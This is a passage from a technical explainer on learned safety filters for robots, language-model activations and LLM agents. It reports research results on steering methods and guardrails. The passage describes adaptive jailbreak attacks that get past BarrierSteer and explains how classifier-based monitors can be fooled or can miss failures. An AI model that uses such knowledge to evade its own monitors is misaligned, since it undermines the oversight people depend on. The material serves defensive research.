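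The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the bags as similar but that the world model had not learned how the stiffer ones move. They acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

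Later designs change parts of this filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value as a barrier function, so the filter can adjust an action smoothly instead of switching to a fallback. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can define a new failure at run time by supplying an image of it.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can make confident predictions about situations its training data did not cover. In one simulation, a car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car continue. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also addresses this problem.

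Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained several networks to predict the next latent state and measured uncertainty by how much the predictions disagreed. Their filter treats excessive disagreement as a failure, so the fallback steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. If even the fallback's action would lead to high uncertainty, an extended version of the filter stops the robot.

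Researchers tested the new filter on the game Jenga, in which a robot arm had to pull a block out of a tower without knocking the tower over. The training data contained 720 runs, 90 of which failed. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. It still fell in 82% of replays with the earlier filter, and in 8% with the new one. The new filter overrode 19% of the actions, compared with 8% for the earlier one. The new filter did much better on these hard cases, but replayed actions don't respond to what the filter does, unlike those of a human player or another controller.

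The simulations also showed that more caution left more attempts unfinished. In 1,000 attempts to pull out the middle block of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one, while the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. A cruder measure, which did not distinguish a lack of training data from ordinary randomness, reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

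### When the latent state omits the danger

Better predictions cannot help if the sensors do not register the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with only the ordinary camera.

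A routine accuracy check would have made the ordinary camera look better than it was. A simple classifier judged 87% of cases correctly using the ordinary camera's data and 97% using infrared, but the 87% was high partly because most cases were safe. The ordinary camera's weakness is much clearer when the two are compared by how much uncertainty about safety they removed, an estimated 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for infrared.

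In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could detect a spill but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. The model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

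This is the observability problem from the car with a slope and a headwind, but it is harder here because a latent state learned from ordinary images may not represent temperature at all. The car's engineer at least knew that the slope existed and could represent uncertainty about it. One remedy is to use the extra sensor only during training, which encourages the network to retain any faint signs of temperature that the ordinary camera records. This made the robot safer but also more conservative.

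Sometimes the camera records the danger but the encoder discards it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but a filter that used the planner's own latent state failed to distinguish the two scenes in any pair. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

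| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels added | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. All three filters were set to miss about 2% of hazards and did so overall, but two of them missed more than a tenth of the hazards caused by the block.

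### Checking a finished filter

The strongest check is *formal verification*, in which a program tries to prove that a condition holds in every state of a given region. If the proof fails, the program may find a state that violates the condition, which the engineer can add to the training data. FOSSIL, one of the tools Schoellig and colleagues list, constructs and verifies neural barrier functions.

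Verification works best on small networks. In many networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 20 units have about a million possible combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but the work still grows quickly. The proof also needs a model of the plant. An engineer could in principle verify a latent filter against its world model, but this would not show that a real bag behaves as the model predicts. According to Mootz and colleagues, a certificate for the latent state carries over to the real plant only with two margins, one for the world model's error and one for differences in safety between real situations that share a latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state.

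*Conformal prediction* needs no model. It uses errors on past cases to set a bound that the error on a new case will exceed with at most a chosen probability. Suppose a network predicts where pedestrians will walk, and an engineer has recorded its error on 99 cases it had not seen before. For a bound that holds 95% of the time, the engineer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest. In general, with n cases and an acceptable error probability δ, the bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, in the sorted list.

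This works because the new case is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the last five. The old and new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from the same unchanging source meet this condition, but successive video frames generally do not, so Seo and colleagues treated each complete run as one case.

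Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, used such bounds to draw a circle around each predicted position of nearby people or robots. They trained a filter to follow the original controller's path as closely as possible while staying outside the circles, and in simulation it reduced one controller's collisions by 80%. To cover a whole journey, they divided the acceptable risk among its steps. A 5% risk over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, and a finite bound then requires at least 399 calibration cases.

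The calibration cases determine what the bound covers. Mootz and colleagues used known hazards, so their bound limits the share of hazards that the filter misses. Seo and colleagues had no examples of unfamiliar situations, so they calibrated on familiar ones, and their bound limits false alarms. For Jenga, they set the alarm threshold so that, with 90% probability, at least 90% of the steps in a new run under familiar conditions would fall below it. This doesn't guarantee that the filter detects any minimum share of dangerous steps.

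The third check is to run the complete system and count failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this probability is 5%. After 1,000 failure-free runs,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.299%,

so the record supports only a failure rate below about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an engineer needs 2,995 failure-free runs, and for one in a million, about 3 million. A single failure raises the requirement for 0.1% from 2,995 to about 4,740. By the same standard, the Skittles filter's 4 spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 51%.

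The runs also have to be independent and representative. A thousand runs with the same bag on the same table provide little evidence about other bags, and a retrained filter needs a new set of runs.

### How a filter changes its own test conditions

An engineer usually calibrates a filter on data recorded before the filter was in use. Once the filter starts to intervene, the plant reaches different states, which the old data do not represent.

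A safety filter's average error can rise once it is switched on, because the filter changes which situations the robot encounters. For example, a robot might spend 99% of its time in open space and 1% near obstacles in the recorded data. If the filter misclassifies 0.5% of situations in open space and 20% of those near obstacles, its average error on that data is 0.695%. With the filter on, the robot no longer crashes into obstacles, but the learned controller keeps pushing it forward while the filter holds it in place, so it now spends 30% of its time near obstacles. The average error becomes 0.7·0.5% + 0.3·20% = 6.35%, about nine times as high, even though the filter has not changed.

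People near a robot can also react to its movements, but Strawn and colleagues assume that they do not. If a filter makes the robot stop more often, pedestrians may start to walk in front of it, and the prediction errors recorded earlier would then no longer apply. The bound in the maze experiment is similarly limited because it covers random pushes, not pushes selected by a planner. Mootz and colleagues leave planner-selected pushes to future work.

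Engineers can record new data with the filter running and recalibrate, but the new threshold changes the robot's behaviour again, so they may have to repeat this until the results stop changing. Avoiding unfamiliar states, as in the Jenga experiment, also helps because it keeps the robot closer to situations that the data cover. The most direct solution is to freeze the whole system and test it under its operating conditions. Those runs already include the effects of the filter, so the calculation for failure-free runs applies. This also takes the most work, since the count of failure-free runs must start again after every change.

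### What has reached deployment

The applications in the review by Schoellig and colleagues include tapering off medication, racing cars, flying drones, managing energy and controlling industrial processes. Most of the examples come from ten years of sessions at one research conference, so they reflect what researchers have tried more than what companies regularly use. Only 38 of the 182 papers from those sessions came with code, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

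One of the more mature techniques keeps an explicit model during design. Engineers compute many solutions with model predictive control and train a network to imitate them, because the network runs much faster. Even for this technique, the review finds extensive theoretical work but only a few applications in hardware, including power electronics, robots and production-grade control units for cars. Filters based on world models are at an earlier stage, and the tests with Skittles, Jenga, wax and rice all took place on laboratory robot arms.

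### Does a statistical guarantee count as a safety guarantee?

Conventional guarantees also depend on data. The proof for the robot near the wall held only for a drift of at most 0.4 metres per second, and somebody had to measure that drift. A statistical guarantee quantifies the remaining risk, and a conformal bound holds however badly the network performs. Such a bound can also form part of a proof about the whole plant. Mootz and colleagues show that if the plant starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, the probability that the filter lets it leave the set of such states in one step is at most δ.

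The objection is that such guarantees usually cover less than people mean by safety. Seo and colleagues describe theirs as covering one component, not the whole filter. The maze experiment shows how an average can hide a serious weakness. A bound for one step also gives little assurance over a long journey, because the longer a planner keeps proposing hazardous actions, the more likely one is to get past the filter, as with a monitor. The assumptions are also harder to check. A robot can measure whether the drift has passed 0.4 metres per second, but it cannot tell from a single new situation whether that situation is exchangeable with last year's data.

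The second argument is stronger for most filters built so far. It is reasonable to call a statement a "safety guarantee" when it covers failures of the complete system, in the conditions where people will use it, at a rate they would accept. A 2% bound on missed hazards is a guarantee only about detection. If a robot meets one hazard an hour and every miss causes an accident, that bound still allows an accident every 50 hours on average.

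## Steering the internal states of a language model

Anyone could see when the robot in the Skittles experiment had failed, even though it had no equations for its plant. A language model's weights amount to exact equations, but nobody can tell from its internal values whether it is about to explain how to make a weapon.

### Known equations, unknown meaning

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of a thousand or more numbers, its *activations*. To treat generation as a dynamical system, researchers take the activations as the state, each new token as a time step, and a vector added to the activations as the control input. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, write this as

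z(t+1) = f(z(t) + u(t)),

where z is the activation of the latest token at one layer, u is the added vector, and f stands for everything the model does until it reaches the same layer for the next token. With u = 0, the model writes as usual.

Karnik and Bansal simplify the model's state to a list of fixed length, z. The exact state is the cache that Pakniyat described, which grows with every token, so two texts with the same z can continue differently. They also assume that the model always picks its most probable next token, whereas most chatbots choose partly at random.

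Other methods treat the layers as time steps. The state moves from the first layer to the last as the model computes a single token, and the controller can adjust it at each layer.

In either version, the engineer can set u directly, without a motor or a throttle in between. But they do not have Al-Eryani's matrix H, which links the state to the safety limit, so every method in this section learns a substitute from labelled examples.

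### Steering as proportional, integral and derivative control

The simplest method, *activation addition*, averages the activations over two sets of texts, such as harmless and harmful ones. It then adds the difference, times a chosen strength, to the activations whenever the model runs. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that this is proportional control, with the difference in averages as the error. Like the cruise controller on the hill, it leaves some error behind. They therefore add the two other terms of a PID controller, the most common feedback controller in industry:

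u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1)),

where r(k) is the difference between the averages at layer k. The proportional and integral terms work as they did for the car, with layers in place of time steps. The derivative term reacts to the change since the last layer, and weakens the push when the difference is already shrinking. If the differences at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the gains are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the terms are 1, 0.7 and −0.2, and the total push is 1.5. The derivative term is useful because integral action tends to overshoot.

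Nguyen and colleagues prove that a loop with proportional and integral terms is stable if q + M·K_i is below 1, where K_i is the integral gain. M is the most that any layer amplifies a small change, and q is the largest share of the error that remains after a layer under proportional control alone. If M is 1.5 and q is 0.7, the condition holds when K_i is below 0.2. Even then, integral action removes only the part of the disturbance that changing the activations can cancel.

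They tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. For the small model Gemma2-2B, a classifier flagged 4.17% of continuations without steering, 0.68% with the best proportional method and 0.51% with all three terms. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. Proportional control produced most of the reduction, and adding the other two terms improved the results by no more than about one standard deviation between runs. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma2-2B and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama3-8B.

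The method uses feedback only during design. Researchers compute each r(k) once, as an average over training texts, and the resulting vectors stay fixed for every user. The deployed system is feed-forward, in the sense used for the car, because it does not measure whether a particular conversation is drifting towards abuse.

Two later methods do measure the activations as the model runs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates each layer by a matrix and applies a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that weighs the squared error against the squared size of the push. The push at each layer depends on the gap between the target and the activation the current prompt produced. The matrices are accurate only near one path through the layers, so the controller must recompute its gains when that path changes. *Closed-Loop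 Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the three PID terms over time to networks that move robots. It needs the integral term because the robot's original training keeps counteracting the steering, and the derivative term because abrupt changes can make the robot's movements oscillate.

### A linear controller with a guarantee

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, call a method *steering* if it nudges activations in a useful direction and *control* only if it provably puts them in a specified region. To define the region, they train a *linear probe* at each layer, a simple classifier that multiplies the activations x by weights W and converts the result into a probability, for instance that the text is toxic. If the probability exceeds the permitted limit p, the controller adds

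θ = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − W·x) · W / ‖W‖²,

the smallest vector that brings it down to p. Otherwise it adds nothing.

In an example with only two activations, W = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5), so W·x is 5 and the probability of toxicity is 99.3%. For a limit of 50%, the logarithm is zero and θ is (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (0.4, −0.3), for which W·x is 0 and the probability is exactly 50%. A limit of 1% would need a θ almost twice as long.

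Cheng and Amo Alonso tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At most layers, the probes identified toxic text with about 90% accuracy and negative sentiment with about 80%, and they distinguished English from Spanish almost perfectly. The controller put the activations in the specified range every time, but this did not always produce the intended text. Lower limits reliably made the text less toxic and less negative, but even the strictest limit did not eliminate toxicity or negativity.

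They also prove that control of the activations would carry over to the text if the probe's score equaled the score of the finished text for every possible activation, including those that no training text produces. They acknowledge that this condition rarely holds. In one test, the controller had to make models continue English prompts in Spanish, and a language classifier estimated the average probability that the results were Spanish.

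| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Parliamentary proceedings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

Gemma often answered in French or Portuguese. The formula puts the activations in the "Spanish" region for any prompt, so the guarantee held even when the model wrote in the wrong language.

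### Looking ahead with a value function

Karnik and Bansal use the safety value from reachability analysis to estimate where the text is heading, whereas a probe scores the text so far. They define the margin to failure, ℓ, as 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on tweets. They train a network to predict the safety value, V, which is the lowest value ℓ will reach if the model continues without intervention. When V falls to a chosen threshold, their filter tries small random changes to the activations and applies the one with the highest predicted V.

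This V is calculated for the case of no intervention, whereas the car's V was calculated for the best possible braking. A negative value therefore means only that the default continuation will turn offensive, and steering may still help.

The monitor for Llama2-7b caught 98.5% of the responses that turned out to be offensive and passed 75% of the harmless ones. On one test set, about 14% of this model's responses were offensive, so at those rates roughly two in five alarms would be correct. The next table shows how far into a response the first correct alarm came, on average, and how often steering fixed a response that would otherwise have been offensive.

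| Model | First alarm, in tokens | Offensive responses made inoffensive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 85% |
| Llama2-7b | 10.2 | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 67% |

Karnik and Bansal describe this as 7 to 10 tokens of advance warning, but the table gives the alarm's position in the response, not its distance from the first offensive word.

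Steered text was often less relevant to the prompt. For Ministral-8B, steered responses scored 0.42 on a measure of similarity to the prompt, compared with about 0.55 for two other methods that prevented far fewer offensive responses. In one example, the filter steered Llama2-7b away from a violent passage, and the model generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

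### How BarrierSteer works

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace the straight boundary of a linear probe with a curved one and enforce it with the barrier condition from conventional safety filters. Their method, BarrierSteer, starts with jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get around a model's safety training. The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on each model, using 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and had a separate language model label each response as safe or unsafe. They recorded the activations at layer 20 for every token, about 2.75 million per model. Each token gets the label of its whole response, so the word "the" counts as unsafe if it appears in an unsafe response.

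They train four small networks, b₁ to b₄, on these data as barrier functions. Training pushes all four outputs towards non-negative values on safe activations and at least one towards a negative value on unsafe ones.

While the model writes, BarrierSteer evaluates the barriers at every token. If all are non-negative, it does nothing. If one is negative, it computes v, the change in the activations since the previous token, and looks for the closest change u that satisfies

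∇b·u + α·b ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest and α sets the strength of the correction. It then replaces the current activations with the previous ones plus u. For a single barrier, the solution is

u = v + s·∇b/‖∇b‖²,

where s is the amount by which v falls short of the condition. The formula changes the movement only along ∇b and leaves all other directions alone.

Suppose the barrier is the position along one line, so that negative positions are unsafe, and α is 0.1. The previous token was at 1 and the new one is at −1. Then v is −2, the condition requires u to be at least 0.1, and the corrected position is 1.1. If instead the previous token was at −2 and the new one is at −3, u is 0.3 and the corrected position is −1.7, which is better than before but still unsafe.

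To enforce several barriers with one formula, BarrierSteer merges them into

B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κ·b₁) + … + e^(−κ·b_K)).

B is never higher than the lowest barrier value, so every constraint holds when B is non-negative. For two barriers with values of 0.5 and 0.1, B is 0.098 when κ is 10 but −0.41 when κ is 1, even though both constraints hold. A small κ therefore makes the corrections more cautious.

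BarrierSteer computes each correction with a closed formula, so it takes only 2.4 milliseconds per token. SaP, an earlier method that uses linear boundaries and finds each correction by iterative search, takes 191 milliseconds.

### Attack success and lost usefulness

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful requests kept out of the training data. Each cell in the table gives the figure without BarrierSteer, then the figure with it. "Fixed attacks" are the nine kinds used in training, and the "adaptive attack" is another that keeps revising its prompts against the defended model. Refusal figures are for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

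| Model | α | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.1 | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
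| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.01 | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer did better against fixed attacks than every alternative in the comparison. SaP, the next best, left attack success rates between 5% and 24%. Usefulness hardly changed except for Qwen2-1.5B, whose mathematics score fell by almost half. The score fell just as much with steering at a tenth of the strength, and by a similar amount with three other steering methods, so the cause may be how the researchers attached steering to this model rather than the barriers.

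The gains came from the direction and size of each correction as well as from detection. When the researchers used the same barriers on Gemma-2-9B only to decide when to add a fixed vector, 18.2% of fixed attacks still succeeded.

Operators would have to tune the steering strength α for each model. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 raised Ministral-8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 68% and cut its mathematics score from 62.6 to 10.3, but barely affected Gemma-2-9B.

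In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged. The last figure needs some caution because the researchers set κ to 0.01, which puts B about 264 below the average of the 14 barriers. Unless the barriers take values in the hundreds, any violation triggers a very large correction. They also set α to 1. At that strength, the same model refused 77% of harmless prompts when steered with its HarmBench barriers. For the merged barriers, they report only the rate of harmful answers, not how often the model refused harmless prompts.

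### When the classifier is wrong

All these guarantees concern the region that a classifier labels safe. If the classifier mislabels a harmful state as safe, that state satisfies the condition and the filter does not change it. Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a barrier that matches the safety of the text for every prompt and response, and no finite set of examples can supply one. They add that the later layers can still turn an apparently safe activation into unsafe text.

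Corrections can make the mismatch worse. A filter moves activations into regions that the classifier labels safe, but these may be regions that no real text produces and where nobody has checked the labels. Karnik and Bansal's filter is especially prone to this error because it picks the candidate with the highest predicted value, which favours candidates whose value the network overestimates.

The scoring can hide such errors. Karnik and Bansal score the steered responses with the same tweet classifier that defined failure during training, and it would probably pass a politely worded recipe for poison. They acknowledge that other kinds of harm, such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm, need other classifiers. Tran and colleagues also use one model both to label the training responses and to score the final ones. If that model consistently labels some kind of harmful answer as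 safe, the barriers will learn to permit such answers and the reported success rate will not count them as failures. Human ratings, or scores from a model that was not used in training, would be better evidence.

### Continuous theory and discrete tokens

The theorem behind BarrierSteer applies to a state that moves smoothly, so the filter can act before the state crosses the boundary. But a language model's activations jump from one token to the next, and the jump may be large simply because the next word is a different kind of word.

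When the boundary is curved, BarrierSteer can meet its condition and still leave the state outside the safe region. Let b = 1 − h², so that the safe region lies between −1 and 1, and let α be 1. Suppose the previous token was at −0.9 and the new one is at 2. At 2, b is −3 and its slope is −4, so the condition requires u to be −0.75 or lower. BarrierSteer sets u to −0.75, which meets the condition exactly, and adds it to the previous state. The new state is −1.65, which is outside the safe region on the opposite side from 2.

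Tran and colleagues address this by limiting their claim. They assume that the smooth model is accurate over a single step, re-evaluate the barriers at every token, and state that one correction may not bring the activations into the safe set. For a state outside the set, they prove only that the violation shrinks under the local model. Cheng and Amo Alonso's controller avoids the problem by using a straight boundary, for which the nearest point on the other side has an exact formula. However, a straight boundary describes harm less well. In the experiment with 14 kinds of harm, replacing the curved barriers with straight ones raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.9% to 2.9%.

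One remedy would be to evaluate the barrier again after each correction and repeat the correction if the result is still negative. BarrierSteer makes at most one correction per token, and each takes 2.4 milliseconds, so the delay from a few more would be acceptable. This would make the guarantee about the activations more reliable, but it would not make the labels more accurate.

### Attackers who adapt

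Attackers look for the states that a classifier gets wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 53% of the time, and this figure varied widely between training runs. At the six other strengths tested, the adaptive attack succeeded between 64% and 73% of the time, about as often as with no defence. BarrierSteer's results against the fixed attacks were therefore a very poor guide to how well it would resist the adaptive one.

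The adaptive attack succeeded much less often against the other three models, and stronger corrections sometimes lowered its success rate further. For Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate from 25% to 3%. But it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7 to 37.8 (guessing scores 25).

Tran and colleagues do not consider BarrierSteer ready for production, and they tested it only on open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Karnik and Bansal leave adaptive attackers to future work. Any such defence requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot add one.

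## Filtering the actions of language-model agents

A company that cannot see a model's activations can still check what the model does. Many language models now work as *agents*, meaning that software turns the model's text into actions, such as steering a car or clicking a button in a web shop, and returns the result as the next input. A wrapper can inspect each action before the software carries it out. Most of these wrappers, which developers call *guardrails*, classify each action as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones.

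### When refusing is unsafe

Refusal is a kind of fallback controller, and it works only where stopping is safe. It suits a chatbot, because withholding an answer about chemical weapons harms nobody. But if a model that steers a car stops issuing commands near an obstacle, the car keeps moving and hits it. Stopping a software agent can cause similar damage. An agent moving customer records to a new database leaves the company with no records if it stops after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones.

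In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails for a language-model agent in a driving simulation. The car travelled at a constant 10 metres per second and had no brakes. Every half second, a language model chose whether to steer left, right or straight on. One guardrail, modelled on the safety classifier Llama Guard, ended the run whenever it predicted a crash. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails tested, but the car reached the finish no more often than it did with no guardrail. The failure rate was low only because the simulation let the guardrail stop the car, even though the car had no brakes.

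### How ReGuard works

The ReGuard guardrail learns a monitor and a *recovery policy*, a fallback controller that chooses a replacement action. It defines failure by outcomes in the world rather than by the model's text. For the car, the failure margin ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the budget minus the total price of the cart, so a $68.50 cart on a $50 budget has a margin of −18.50.

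ReGuard receives a written description of the situation, which it converts into a latent state z. It then applies the safety value function to z, much as the filter in the Skittles experiment did with camera images:

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]},  V(z) = max Q(z, a).

Here a is the proposed action, s′ and z′ are the true and latent states that follow it, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the maximum is over all available actions. Q estimates how close the system will come to failure if the agent takes action a and the recovery policy then does as well as possible. If Q is above zero, ReGuard allows the agent's action. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

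The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres and the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres, so a car heading straight for the centre of an obstacle must start turning at least 8.4 metres from its edge. The car covers 5 metres per step. At 11 metres it can still turn away, but another step straight ahead would leave it 6 metres from the obstacle and certain to crash, so ReGuard should reject "straight on" at that point. A monitor that checks only whether the next step ends in a crash gives no warning until the car is 1 metre away, which is too late to avoid the obstacle.

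Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator that reports the margin after each action. Training adjusts the model's score for each possible answer towards

(1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)},

where a′ is the next action and γ is 0.99. The small weight on the immediate margin makes the repeated updates converge. For driving, they extended the equation so that the car also had to reach the finish, since a car that circled forever on the 60-metre-wide road would never fail. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card. Nobody had to label any text as safe or unsafe, and the finished guardrail can protect other agents without access to their weights.

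### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the main driving test, each system steered the car for the whole route. The table compares ReGuard's recovery policy with a filter that received the true state, a policy trained on another language model's assessment of each action, and two general-purpose models without special training.

| System | Reached the finish | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
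| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a model's opinion | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the performance of the filter that used the true state, although it used only text. As a guardrail, it also gave the highest success rates for three Llama agents with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Pandya and colleagues attribute part of this to training the monitor and the recovery policy together. As evidence, they combined the Llama Guard-style monitor with a separately trained recovery policy that reached the finish in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. The combination barely improved on the unprotected agents, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and activated the recovery policy too late. This shows that the monitor has to look further ahead, but not that the two parts must be trained together.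 Showing that would require pairing ReGuard's monitor with the separately trained policy, and they report no such test.

The shopping test is much weaker evidence. The guardrail could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50, and it succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with 7, and untrained Llama models with 4 or 5. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least as large as that between 7 and 5 more than half the time by chance. The task can also be solved exactly just by removing the most expensive items first.

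In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver, played by another language model, instead of steering. The driver reached the finish in 44.9% of runs alone and in 64.2% with ReGuard, which gave advice at 62% of the steps. The researchers included the correct action in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured whether its advice was well timed and persuasive, not whether it could work out the correct action itself. When the driver received advice at every step, it finished 82.4% of runs with the untrained version of the same model and 84.9% with ReGuard. Training raised success more, from 42.9% to 53.3%, with a driver that did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent.

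Newer models have replaced all the language models in these comparisons, and GPT-5 ran with as little reasoning as possible, so the gap between ReGuard and an untrained model could be much smaller today.

### A monitor that overrates its recovery policy

ReGuard's monitor rejected only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed, so it passed many that it should have rejected. It rarely made the opposite error, rejecting just 1% of the actions after which the best possible recovery would have kept the car safe. The monitor therefore seems to predict whether an ideal driver could recover, but ReGuard's recovery policy is less skilled than an ideal driver.

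The maximum in the value equation may contribute to this. Suppose all three steering choices at the next step lead to a crash, and the network wrongly scores each as safe 20% of the time. If these errors are independent, at least one choice looks safe 49% of the time, and the maximum selects it. The training method, double Q-learning, reduces this bias without removing it.

An engineer could raise the threshold so that an action passes only if its Q is well above zero. To set the threshold, they could let the real recovery policy take over in many simulated situations and record when it fails. They could then use conformal prediction on those records to bound missed failures. Pandya and colleagues mention this option but offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard.

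### Why an average is the wrong score

Another weakness of the value equation is that it averages over outcomes, so an action can pass despite a substantial risk of failure. A more skilled recovery policy would not fix this. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a margin of +1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1. Its average margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so it passes, even though it causes a failure one time in ten. If the margin can only be +1 or −1, the average is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of failure, and the switching rule passes any action with p below 50%.

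The risk also accumulates over successive actions, because Q is calculated on the assumption that the recovery policy will take over after the present action. Each risky action is therefore scored as if it were the last. If an agent proposed ten such actions in a row, the monitor would allow them all, and the probability of failure would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The driving tests could not reveal this because each action in the simulator had only one possible result.

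Robot filters often use the worst outcome instead of the average. For a software agent, that would forbid almost everything, since nearly any click could conceivably go wrong. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, limit the probability of failure instead. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation to make a change. The probability of irreversible harm within k steps is then

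V_k(s) = max Σ P(s′|s, a)·V_(k−1)(s′),

where V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has halted. The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions that the filter permits in state s. The designer removes permitted actions until V for the whole task is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the action with a 10% chance of failure would be forbidden.

The probabilities P come from logs of earlier tasks, with an allowance for limited data. If an action has m possible results and n records, the allowance is half of

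β = √((2/n)·ln((2ᵐ − 2)·R/δ)),

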